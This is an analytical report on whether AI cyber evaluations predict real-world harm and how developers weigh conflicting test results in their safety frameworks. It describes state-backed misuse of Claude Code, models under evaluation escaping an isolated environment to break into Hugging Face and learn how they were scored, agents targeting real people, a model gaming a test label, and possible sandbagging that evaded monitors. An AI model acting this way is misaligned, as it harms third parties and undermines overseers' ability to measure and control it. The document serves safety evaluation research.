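RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and that the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung. Participants in the trial had used the models as chatbots and had eight hours.

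A chatbot trial measures both the quality of the model's advice and the person's ability to carry it out. Once an agent does the work, the person's ability hardly matters. Suppose 2% of novices can finish a chain alone and 4% can with a chatbot. The uplift is 2 percentage points. If novices then get an agent that they can run and that finishes the chain 95% of the time, the uplift rises to 93 points. The earlier estimate was correct for the chatbot, but it no longer predicts what novices can do.

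RAND changed both the model and the way of using it, so we can't tell from the rerun which change mattered more. Testing Claude Code with Opus 4.1 on the same challenges would help separate the two effects. If it also solved the harder chains, then the trial's result was out of date from the start.

No novices took part in the rerun, so it was not an uplift trial. Novices might write worse prompts, give up after a refusal or fail to notice a stuck process. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on progress another model had left on the target, which saved time and money. Resetting the target between runs would remove that advantage.

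The rerun also suggests that a model with no full completions on a campaign-level test may still finish many shorter operations for an unskilled user. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 of 32 steps on The Last Ones without finishing it, yet between them, it and Sonnet solved every task in RAND's set.

Trials would stay useful for longer if researchers could repeat them easily. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who work on such trials, and lists shared task libraries and versioned test set-ups among the emerging solutions. Researchers could first run each new agent through a saved set of challenges, then recruit people only for those it can't finish alone.

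### Attacks on real organisations

Some attackers were already using agents in September 2025, when RAND began its trial of participants asking chatbots for advice. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected that month. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

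Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check its results.

Later cases involved a wider range of attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers suspected state groups, criminals and political activists whose activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI directly carried out or coordinated the attack. In one, criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, a lone activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously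 undocumented flaw, then used it to break into at least four websites.

These cases show what attackers did with the models, but they don't establish how much the models helped. Anthropic judged uplift itself, based on speed, scale and depth, and chose the most notable cases. It also couldn't observe attackers who used other companies' models or no model at all.

Test scores are harder to use as forecasts when access to models differs. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, but Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its Mythos models. Attackers used weaker models that were easier to get, so ranking Anthropic's models by campaign score would not have predicted which ones caused the most harm. A high score can be a correct sign that a model is dangerous even if no harm follows, because the developer may restrict the model in response.

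### Skill and orchestration among banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, so its findings depend less on the choice of a few examples. The researchers recorded which attack techniques each account used Claude for, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact.

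Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques had a similarly weak correlation (r = 0.27). The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored 100 but used 30 techniques, no more than several low-risk accounts did. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to orchestration, because it had built software that let Claude link many stages of an attack.

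Only 54 accounts used Claude to move between machines inside a network. They averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Most of the others used Claude for preparation, such as writing malware or making it harder to detect.

These findings give only limited support to campaign-level tests, which measure the ability to link stages. The risk score is Anthropic's assessment of how concerning each case was, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Because the score includes the model's contribution, an account that lets Claude run most of an attack will tend to score highly by design. The sample also includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so the correlation with skill could differ among attackers in general.

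### The rise in attacks since September 2026

According to Martin, the NCSC linked the rise in AI-assisted attacks to tools it considered faster, more exhaustive and cheaper than people attacking without them. The tools were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. The most prominent was Artex, which the FBI said both criminals and state-sponsored groups used.

As late as 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities being discovered. A researcher who used data only up to October to check whether test scores predict real exploitation could therefore have concluded that high scores were a false alarm.

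### Break-ins by models under evaluation

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026) reports OpenAI's account. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had reduced some safeguards for the test. The models reached the internet from a supposedly isolated research environment and identified Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the benchmark.

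METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The incident is evidence of what a large group of agents can do and may attempt, but not of uplift, because no human attacker was using them.

AISI had a separate incident the same month. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs on two cyber ranges. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

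OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models used a basic vulnerability to exploit a real website during CTF-style testing by Irregular, apparently mistaking the site for part of the simulation. In these two cases, the target's defences mattered more than whether the test was a puzzle or a range, because an alert person stopped the range agent and the puzzle-solving model got into a poorly protected site.

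### What the tests would have suggested

The earlier test results would have supported different expectations about these events:

| Event | Expectation from task scores | Expectation from campaign scores | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Useful help with separate steps | No complete operations without people | AI did most of the work, with human approval at key points |
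| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | High skill at separate steps | Some complete operations | A large group of agents broke in |
| Rise in attacks, from September 2026 | Little danger from the hardest exploit puzzles, more from ordinary tasks | Cheap attacks on poorly defended networks | Cheap, noisy attacks on known weaknesses |

These expectations are reconstructions made with hindsight, so they are much weaker evidence than predictions recorded in advance.

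In late 2025, no model that Irregular had tested could solve any of its scenarios. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. The espionage campaign is consistent with both findings, since its operators had to approve steps and check results. But a few minutes of human supervision were enough to make the model dangerous, so the zero scores did not mean that the risk was low.

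The Hugging Face break-in shows why the number of attempts matters. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 28% of its attempts at Irregular's scenarios. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 96% chance of producing at least one success. Hugging Face may have been harder or easier to break into than the scenarios, and the agents did not act independently. Still, a modest average score should not have been reassuring when hundreds of agents could try. Neither task-level nor campaign-level tests measured whether the agents would try.

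A test's difficulty seems to have mattered more for forecasting the rise in autumn 2026 than whether it was task-level or campaign-level. Kimi K3's one completed run on The Last Ones and GLM-5.2's strong results on AISI's narrow tasks would both have given some warning about open models, but Kimi K3's failures on the hardest exploit puzzles would not. The comparison is loose because the NCSC did not identify the models attackers used.

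### Tests on real systems

Testing models on real systems removes one source of doubt, because nobody has planted a route for the model to find. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a copy of the institute's own research platform. The copy had the same defences as the original but no real users or data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not see.

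One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, but a more advanced one caught some of the aggressive behaviour. Noisy attacks are therefore easy to detect only with suitable monitoring.

AISI found that the models had different strengths and might suit different approaches, but it did not name or rank the models. Asking a model to review source code produced the most reports of serious problems, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers had to sort them. Letting an agent probe the live system, or having a security researcher direct it, gave more conclusive findings. Counting suspected flaws would have made code review look best, even though it created the most work for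 people.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (June 2026) reports that teams from nine UK government organisations used AI to search public government code for a month. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. Some findings were critical, and others were already known or blocked by other protections.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that a high benchmark score does not necessarily lead to finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. With a good workflow, many frontier and near-frontier models scanned code about equally well. Differences in their benchmark scores may therefore be a poor predictor of which model would help a skilled team more, at least for this kind of work. The project did not measure uplift because it had no comparison group searching the same code without AI.

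With FrontierCyber, Irregular tries to make tests on real systems comparable. Before a run, it estimates each challenge's difficulty from features such as how much security scrutiny the target has already had and how many steps the challenge is likely to take. It then checks the estimate against what the models achieve. Hidden markers record partial progress, so a model that finds a real flaw but does not reach the goal still gets credit.

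Irregular points out that a newly found flaw may sit in code that a real deployment never runs, or that an attacker can't reach. A benchmark that requires the model to reach a goal through the flaw is therefore closer to a real attack than a count of flaws found. Irregular reports that newer generations of models have made measurable jumps, but it has not yet published scores for named models that anyone could compare with later attacks.

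### Skilled attackers and unskilled users

These results may differ because task scores forecast how much a model helps skilled attackers, who can plan and coordinate an operation themselves, while campaign scores forecast what unskilled people can hand over to a model entirely.

The espionage campaign fits the first half of this hypothesis. A professional group did real damage when models were completing none of Irregular's scenarios, because the group supplied the targets, the coordinating software and the checks. A hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box provides similar evidence. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams using AI agents and weaker results for less skilled ones. However, the 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed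 in more than their tools.

In RAND's two studies, novices gained little measurable benefit from chatbots on the harder chains, but an agent then finished the same chains with almost no help. The difference was that novices could delegate more of the operation to the agent.

Other evidence fits less well. In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants on the easiest chain. That difference may be chance, or the technical participants may have had less room to improve. They were also below expert level, so the trial provides little evidence about highly skilled attackers. The government project suggests that small differences in task scores may not matter even where models help experts.

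Coordination increasingly comes from software that anyone can download, but the hypothesis also assumes that it comes from either the person or the model. An unskilled attacker who combines such software with a model that is good at separate steps could achieve more than the model's campaign score with a simple scaffold would suggest. Campaign-level tests will forecast delegation better if they run the model with the software that attackers use.

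The evidence lacks an experiment that varies the model's scores and the user's skill separately. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 would be a useful pair because they score similarly on AISI's narrow tasks, but Opus 4.6 gets further on The Last Ones. Researchers could randomly assign skilled and unskilled people to work without AI or with one of the two models, using the same scaffold for both models. If the hypothesis is right, the models should help skilled people about equally, but Opus 4.6 should help unskilled people more than GLM-5.2 would.

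If unskilled people finished 30% of the time with GLM-5.2 and 60% with Opus 4.6, about 40 people per group would usually be enough to detect the gap. If skilled people finished 50% of the time with either model, showing that the gap is smaller among them would take about 80 per group. With six groups, the experiment would need roughly 480 people, three times as many as RAND's trial.

A field study would need far better records. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. To test a forecast, the database would have to record the model, the attacker's skill, the target's defences and failed attempts, since a success rate can't be calculated from successful attacks alone. It would also have to cover many models. With only five, the ranking by test score would have to match the ranking by measured uplift exactly for the correlation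 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

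## How safety frameworks treat conflicting results

Developers have to choose safeguards before anyone knows which kind of test best predicts harm. Their safety frameworks define the abilities that matter but mostly don't specify what to do when tests of those abilities disagree.

When test results conflict, the decision depends heavily on the burden of proof. Suppose a model does well on exploit puzzles but fails every simulated attack. This evidence is too mixed to raise the model's rating if the developer must show that it has a dangerous ability, but the rating goes up if the developer must show that it lacks the ability. OpenAI has used both standards for cybersecurity, less than a year apart.

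### What the written thresholds ask for

The Frontier Model Forum listed its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. Judging by their wording, they call for different kinds of evidence:

| Developer | What crosses the threshold | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Uplift that lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Uplift trial |
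| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Uplift trial or campaign-level test |
| Google DeepMind (level 1) | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Uplift trial, plus an estimate of harm |
| Meta (Cyber 1) | Automated takeover of a well-protected, company-sized network | Campaign-level test |
| Meta (Cyber 2) | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software | Task-level test on real software |
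| Microsoft (High) | Meaningful uplift to people of low to medium skill in highly disruptive attacks | Uplift trial |
| OpenAI (High) | Automating whole operations, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Campaign-level or task-level test |

The same pair of results could therefore lead to different ratings at different companies. A model that finds critical flaws in popular software but can't navigate a network would meet Meta's second threshold but not its first. Neither result would be enough to determine whether the model meets a threshold based on uplift.

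The Forum recommends that developers base decisions on combined evidence from several evaluations, since a single result is unlikely to be clear-cut. It suggests checking whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at five things: planning attacks, finding unknown flaws, writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges, and attacking a hardened target by itself. Task-level or path-level tests can cover most of these, but the last requires something close to a campaign. The Forum wants developers to consider the five together, but it does not specify how many a model must show or whether failure at the last outweighs success at the others. It acknowledges that the right combination of evidence is still unclear.

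The Forum also observes that most thresholds concern attackers with little skill and that frameworks generally don't address well-resourced groups. If task scores mainly indicate how much a model helps skilled attackers, these thresholds give developers little reason to act on the scores until the model can carry out most of an attack for a novice.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has stricter process requirements. Under its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers and leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments. They must run state-of-the-art evaluations, which can include question sets, task-based tests, simulations, red-teaming and uplift studies. They should match their elicitation to what a plausible attacker could achieve,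 and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. They must also report why they consider the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning.

The code does not rank one kind of test above another. But a safety margin favours caution when results conflict, because disagreement between good tests is a sign of uncertainty. The reporting duty also makes it harder for a developer to leave an awkward result unexplained.

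### OpenAI's rule for High

OpenAI set out its most explicit rule in December 2025, in its card for GPT-5.2-Codex. According to OpenAI, past incidents that caused severe harm by either route to High had all required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. The company used three tests to cover them:

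| Test | What counted as success | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Professional-level CTFs | At least one solution in 12 attempts | Isolated skills and pre-scripted routes |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on real web applications) | Success on a single attempt, averaged over three runs | Web applications only |
| Cyber range with 11 scenarios | At least one success in 16 attempts per scenario | No active defenders, and fewer distractions than a real network |

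Excelling on all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, so falling short on any one of them could rule out that rating.

This rule is reasonable if each test is easier than the ability it stands for. A model that cannot cross an undefended network probably cannot cross a defended one, while a model that can might still be caught. But the rule fits poorly with OpenAI's definition, which a model can meet just by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A model that was excellent at this but failed the range could meet the definition but not the rule. OpenAI would presumably reply that past attackers needed all three skills. They did, but a model could supply one skill to a group that already had the others.

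GPT-5.2-Codex was OpenAI's best model so far on the CTFs and did slightly better than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on CVE-Bench, but it passed 8 of the 11 range scenarios, while the older model had passed 9. A one-scenario difference is no evidence that the newer model was worse at whole operations. It also passed one scenario that no earlier model had solved, though by a route OpenAI had not intended.

The range's scoring was quite lenient, since a model that succeeds in only 10% of attempts has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. The CTFs also gave credit for a single success, so only CVE-Bench measured consistency, and OpenAI found that the model was less consistent than High would require. The company's leadership and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such evidence, gave the same reason for keeping the model below High. CVE-Bench, a task-level test, therefore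 seems to have counted more against a High rating than the range did.

Two months later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High even though the model had completed none of Irregular's scenarios. The two decisions are compatible if the December rule covered how to establish that a model is High and the February decision was a precaution. But the precaution triggered the stronger safeguards without the proof the rule required, so the choice of standard mattered more than any single score.

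### The first Critical rating

OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for models at Critical, the level above High, both during development and before release. A model reaches Critical if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

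OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical because the model could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. In early August, after expert assessments and a few days of preliminary tests, the company could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Before the evidence was conclusive, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

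Most of the evidence came from tests of whether models could find and exploit flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes six automated benchmarks, none of which is a cyber range. OpenAI had retired its CTFs and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them. On one of the new benchmarks, which covers software components similar to those in OpenAI's own systems, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown.

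Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI questioned the result because in one task the model failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra again produced full exploits much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

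OpenAI's experts also gave Astra real, widely used software to attack. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account in under 12 hours.

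These operations were long, but each had a single target, so they were closer to path-level tests than to campaigns. Unlike the December range, they were about as hard as the ability they represented, at least for each target. Success was therefore direct evidence for the first route to Critical.

Irregular's results were less clear. Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But OpenAI also reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and that Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

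OpenAI does not explain how it weighed this against its own tests. One possible explanation is that a model's failure is weaker evidence than its success. The company describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or longer runs might reveal more. If OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser, Irregular's failures on other targets don't disprove that.

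The definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI describes two hardened targets in detail. It has withheld their names and settings because some systems remain unpatched. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from judging how hard the targets were or how well the results would carry over to others. The evidence for a large advance in exploitation is strong, but the conclusion that it extends to "many" such systems depends more on OpenAI's judgement.

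Campaign-level evidence played a smaller part. Astra's 59% average on CyScenarioBench supported the rating, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which reports the Zero Energy results, appeared three months after OpenAI's decision. The company nevertheless assesses misuse "at the operation and campaign level" when it designs safeguards. Its scenarios include disrupting industrial control systems and carrying out a major intrusion into international finance. OpenAI thus rated the model's capability mostly on exploitation tests, but considered whole operations when deciding what its safeguards had to prevent.

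OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) makes the roles of different tests more explicit. For biology and AI self-improvement, it has separate sections for evaluations "used to assess" a level and for "additional informational assessments". The cyber section has a similar division, but its main evaluations were only "used to inform the assessment" of Critical. The softer wording suggests OpenAI leaves more room for judgement in cybersecurity. Separating the two groups makes it harder to give extra weight to a convenient result or play down an unwelcome one, provided the company sorts the tests before it sees the scores.

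### OpenAI's ratings in biology and self-improvement

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It compares the model with experts on four written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Because models refuse some questions, OpenAI also calculates an upper bound by counting each refusal as a correct answer:

| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Upper bound |
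|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds on the upper bound, but only two on its actual answers. OpenAI suspects the last two tests in the table may be saturated and is considering retiring them. Without them, Astra would be above the threshold on one test and below it on the other. OpenAI treats the model as High anyway and calls the decision precautionary.

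It adds that laboratory uplift studies could eventually change this conclusion. A trial could therefore later lower a rating that written tests had raised. The trial with 153 novices would be weak evidence for lowering the rating, because it could not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

OpenAI's Critical level covers expert work on new threats and fully automated development. To assess it, OpenAI uses four tests in which the model predicts the results of biological experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The thresholds are preliminary and based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI argues that one of the tasks, predicting how small changes affect a protein, is more constrained than open-ended design, so a low score may indicate limited ability. The December cyber rule follows the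 same logic. A low score can reasonably block a rating if the test is easier than the real work and the model is trying.

Self-improvement ratings depend on AI research tasks. A High rating corresponds to the performance of a capable mid-career research engineer. In September, Astra solved about 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which was below the threshold for that test. It also did well at speeding up the training of a small model, but OpenAI cautioned that this did not show it could run training at the largest scale.

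OpenAI was more willing to generalise from single tasks in cybersecurity than in self-improvement, with good reason. One working exploit against a popular browser can do serious harm, while one faster training run does not replace a researcher. By November the judgement on self-improvement had changed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, below that level.

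### Anthropic

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections, a stricter set of rules on security and misuse, as a precaution. It did so although the benefit from the model in its planning trial fell slightly below its limit of 2.8 times the baseline. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold requiring these protections, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

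A strict reading of the trial would have left the safeguards unchanged. But the groups were small, so a result this close to the limit could easily have fallen on the other side in a repeat. Anthropic's decision made sense given that uncertainty, though it also shows that the company did not treat the 2.8 figure as a fixed cut-off.

Anthropic has a lower biology threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, although it already treated the earlier Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in his review of Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden advance before it happened. Anthropic's spring trial with biologists gives his doubt some support, because although nobody in the trial produced a complete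 protocol, complete protocols could appear fairly suddenly.

For autonomy, Anthropic has used human judgement to rule out a capability threshold when benchmarks no longer could. Its threshold for automated AI research described a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could easily rule this out. Anthropic surveyed employees who used the model heavily, and none of them thought it could fully replace such a researcher.

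The survey covered parts of the job that short tests leave out, such as working for weeks with little direction. But the AI company's own employees are not independent judges, and METR's 2025 trial showed that experienced software developers can badly misjudge how much AI is helping them. That trial was about speed, and it may be easier to judge whether a model can replace a colleague. Even so, a survey would be more convincing alongside a record of real projects that the model had attempted alone.

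The policy treated cybersecurity less formally. In 2025 Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but did not specify the safeguards a model with that ability would need. A developer can still restrict a model in response to test results without first deciding that it has crossed a threshold. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only a small group access to Mythos Preview.

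### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Its early-warning tests have a lower alert threshold, so that the company has time to respond before a model reaches a critical level. An alert leads to closer assessment and a response plan, but it does not mean that the model has already reached that level.

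In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for the first level of cyber uplift, mainly because of its results on challenges that test key hacking skills. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached that level but that a version released in the following months might. The company tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

A company can first use cheap task-level tests to flag a model that may be dangerous, then gather slower evidence to check whether it is as dangerous as the tests suggest. This way, the company does not have to treat a high task-level score as proof of danger, and it has less reason to ignore one.

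An alert based only on task-level tests would miss a model that is better at whole operations than at the chosen tasks. For example, if a full exploit on ExploitBench had been the only trigger for further testing, nobody would have found that Kimi K3 could complete The Last Ones. Including a few runs on a simple cyber range in the early-warning tests would reduce this risk and add only a modest amount of testing.

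### Who decides, and on what evidence

The developers' decisions show which evidence has mattered in practice:

| Developer and domain | Evidence that raised a rating or concern | Evidence that kept a rating down |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Exploit benchmarks and expert-led attacks on real software (GPT-6 Astra) | Inconsistent exploitation (GPT-5.2-Codex); no complete attacks on hardened targets (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
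| OpenAI, biology | Written tests of laboratory knowledge (GPT-6 Astra, High) | Tests of predicting experimental results (GPT-6 Astra, Critical) |
| OpenAI, self-improvement | AI research evaluations (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Debugging score below the threshold (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Anthropic, biology | A planning trial close to its limit (Opus 4) | Company judgement (Mythos 5.2) |
| Anthropic, autonomy | Benchmarks near the limit (Opus 4.5) | Staff survey (Opus 4.5) |
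| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | Tests of key hacking skills (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Further assessment by the company (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Task-level tests raised ratings or concerns in most of these cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on whole operations helped keep it below Critical, but OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High even though it also failed on them. Uplift trials mattered most in Anthropic's biology assessments.

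In every case, the developer made the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. Under Anthropic's policy when it released Opus 4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the decision. Google DeepMind relies on internal governance bodies. Outside testers such as Irregular and SecureBio provide evidence but cannot veto a rating.

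Developers have good reasons not to base decisions automatically on a score. Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench was partly inflated, but under a fixed rule it would have counted in full. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test after finding that some versions of the model could use a label in the test software to work out how many correct answers to expect. Tests can also saturate within months, so a sensible threshold may mean little a year later.

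But relying on judgement makes decisions hard to compare or check. The Forum concedes that subjective terms such as "significant" uplift may prevent consistent safety benchmarks across companies. Developers also have a commercial interest in a lower rating, because a higher one can delay a product. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical and delayed parts of its development and release, so commercial interest does not always decide the rating. But an outsider cannot tell from a published summary whether the company would have reached the same conclusion if the test results had been slightly different.

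The reliability of low scores is a growing problem because low scores keep a model from getting a higher rating. Mowshowitz worries that GPT-6.2 Astra may have deliberately underperformed in biology, where its scores on the High-level tests fell slightly. He doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating there, but he isn't confident. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. In adversarial tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already found that the model could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without its monitors noticing.

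That does not show that either model held back on the biology tests. OpenAI had set up the adversarial tests to push the model into evading its monitors, and in its other evaluations GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. But failing a test that is easier than the real work justifies a lower rating only if the model tried to pass. A developer that uses low scores to conclude that a model is below a threshold therefore needs separate evidence that the model tried, such as similar results from a version trained to do its best on those tasks.

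## Ways to combine conflicting results into one decision

When two tests disagree, a developer can miss a dangerous model or put needless safeguards on a harmless one. Doctors have the same problem when two tests for a disease conflict, and medical statistics offers some simple rules for it. The rules only help if testers have matched the conditions of the two tests, since no rule can correct for a campaign that failed because its token budget was too small.

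### Four decision rules

In what follows, a positive result is one that suggests danger, meaning that the model passes the task-level test or completes the campaign.

The most cautious rule is to apply safeguards if either test is positive. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls this "believe the positive". It reduces misses, because a dangerous model goes without safeguards only if both tests miss it. The main drawback is more false alarms, which lead to restrictions on harmless models. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, the combined false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the two separate rates.

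The opposite rule, "believe the negative", counts a model as having a dangerous capability only if both tests are positive. This reduces false alarms but increases misses. It also requires a campaign-level test for every model, unless the developer stops testing a model that fails the task-level test.

Screening and confirmation uses the two tests in sequence and stops if the first is negative. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tropical diseases, describes how HIV programmes use a sensitive test to find everyone who may be infected, then a more specific test to confirm the cases. The second test can be expensive because fewer people need it. An AI developer could give every model task-level tests and run campaigns only on models that succeed at those. This produces the same errors as running both tests on every model and requiring both to be positive, but it takes fewer campaigns.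 It would miss a model like Kimi K3, which failed the hardest exploit puzzles but completed a range.

The remaining option is to combine all the evidence into one probability. The developer starts with an estimate of how likely the danger is, updates it with each test result, and adds the safeguard if the final probability is high enough to justify it. This can reduce either missed dangers or unnecessary safeguards, depending on how serious the developer considers each error. However, someone has to supply the probabilities, and few of them rest on good data.

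### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model provides dangerous uplift. The model then passes a task-level test but fails a campaign:

| Result | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the task-level test | 95% | 60% |
| Fails the campaign | 30% | 90% |

Imagine 10,000 such models. Of the 3,000 dangerous ones, 2,850 pass the tasks, and 855 of those fail the campaign. Of the 7,000 harmless ones, 4,200 pass the tasks and 3,780 of those fail the campaign. The probability that a model with this pair of results is dangerous is therefore:

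*855 ÷ (855 + 3,780) = 18%*

The task-level pass raised the probability from 30% to 40%, and the campaign failure lowered it to 18%. The model is probably harmless, but that doesn't settle what to do. If missing a real danger costs ten times as much as a needless safeguard, acting is right whenever the probability *p* satisfies:

*10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)*

The safeguard is worth applying when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, so the developer should still apply it. The decision would be different if the initial estimate had been below 16%, if a miss were less than 4.4 times as bad as a needless safeguard, or if dangerous models failed this campaign less than 13% of the time. People who disagree about the decision can check which of these figures they disagree about.

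The same numbers allow a comparison of the four rules. The last column counts a miss as 10 and a needless safeguard as 1:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Needless safeguards | Campaigns run | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act if either is positive | 45 | 4,480 | 2,950 | 4,930 |
| Act only if both are | 1,005 | 420 | 10,000 | 10,470 |
| Screen, then confirm | 1,005 | 420 | 7,050 | 10,470 |
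| Weigh probabilities | 45 | 4,480 | 2,950 | 4,930 |

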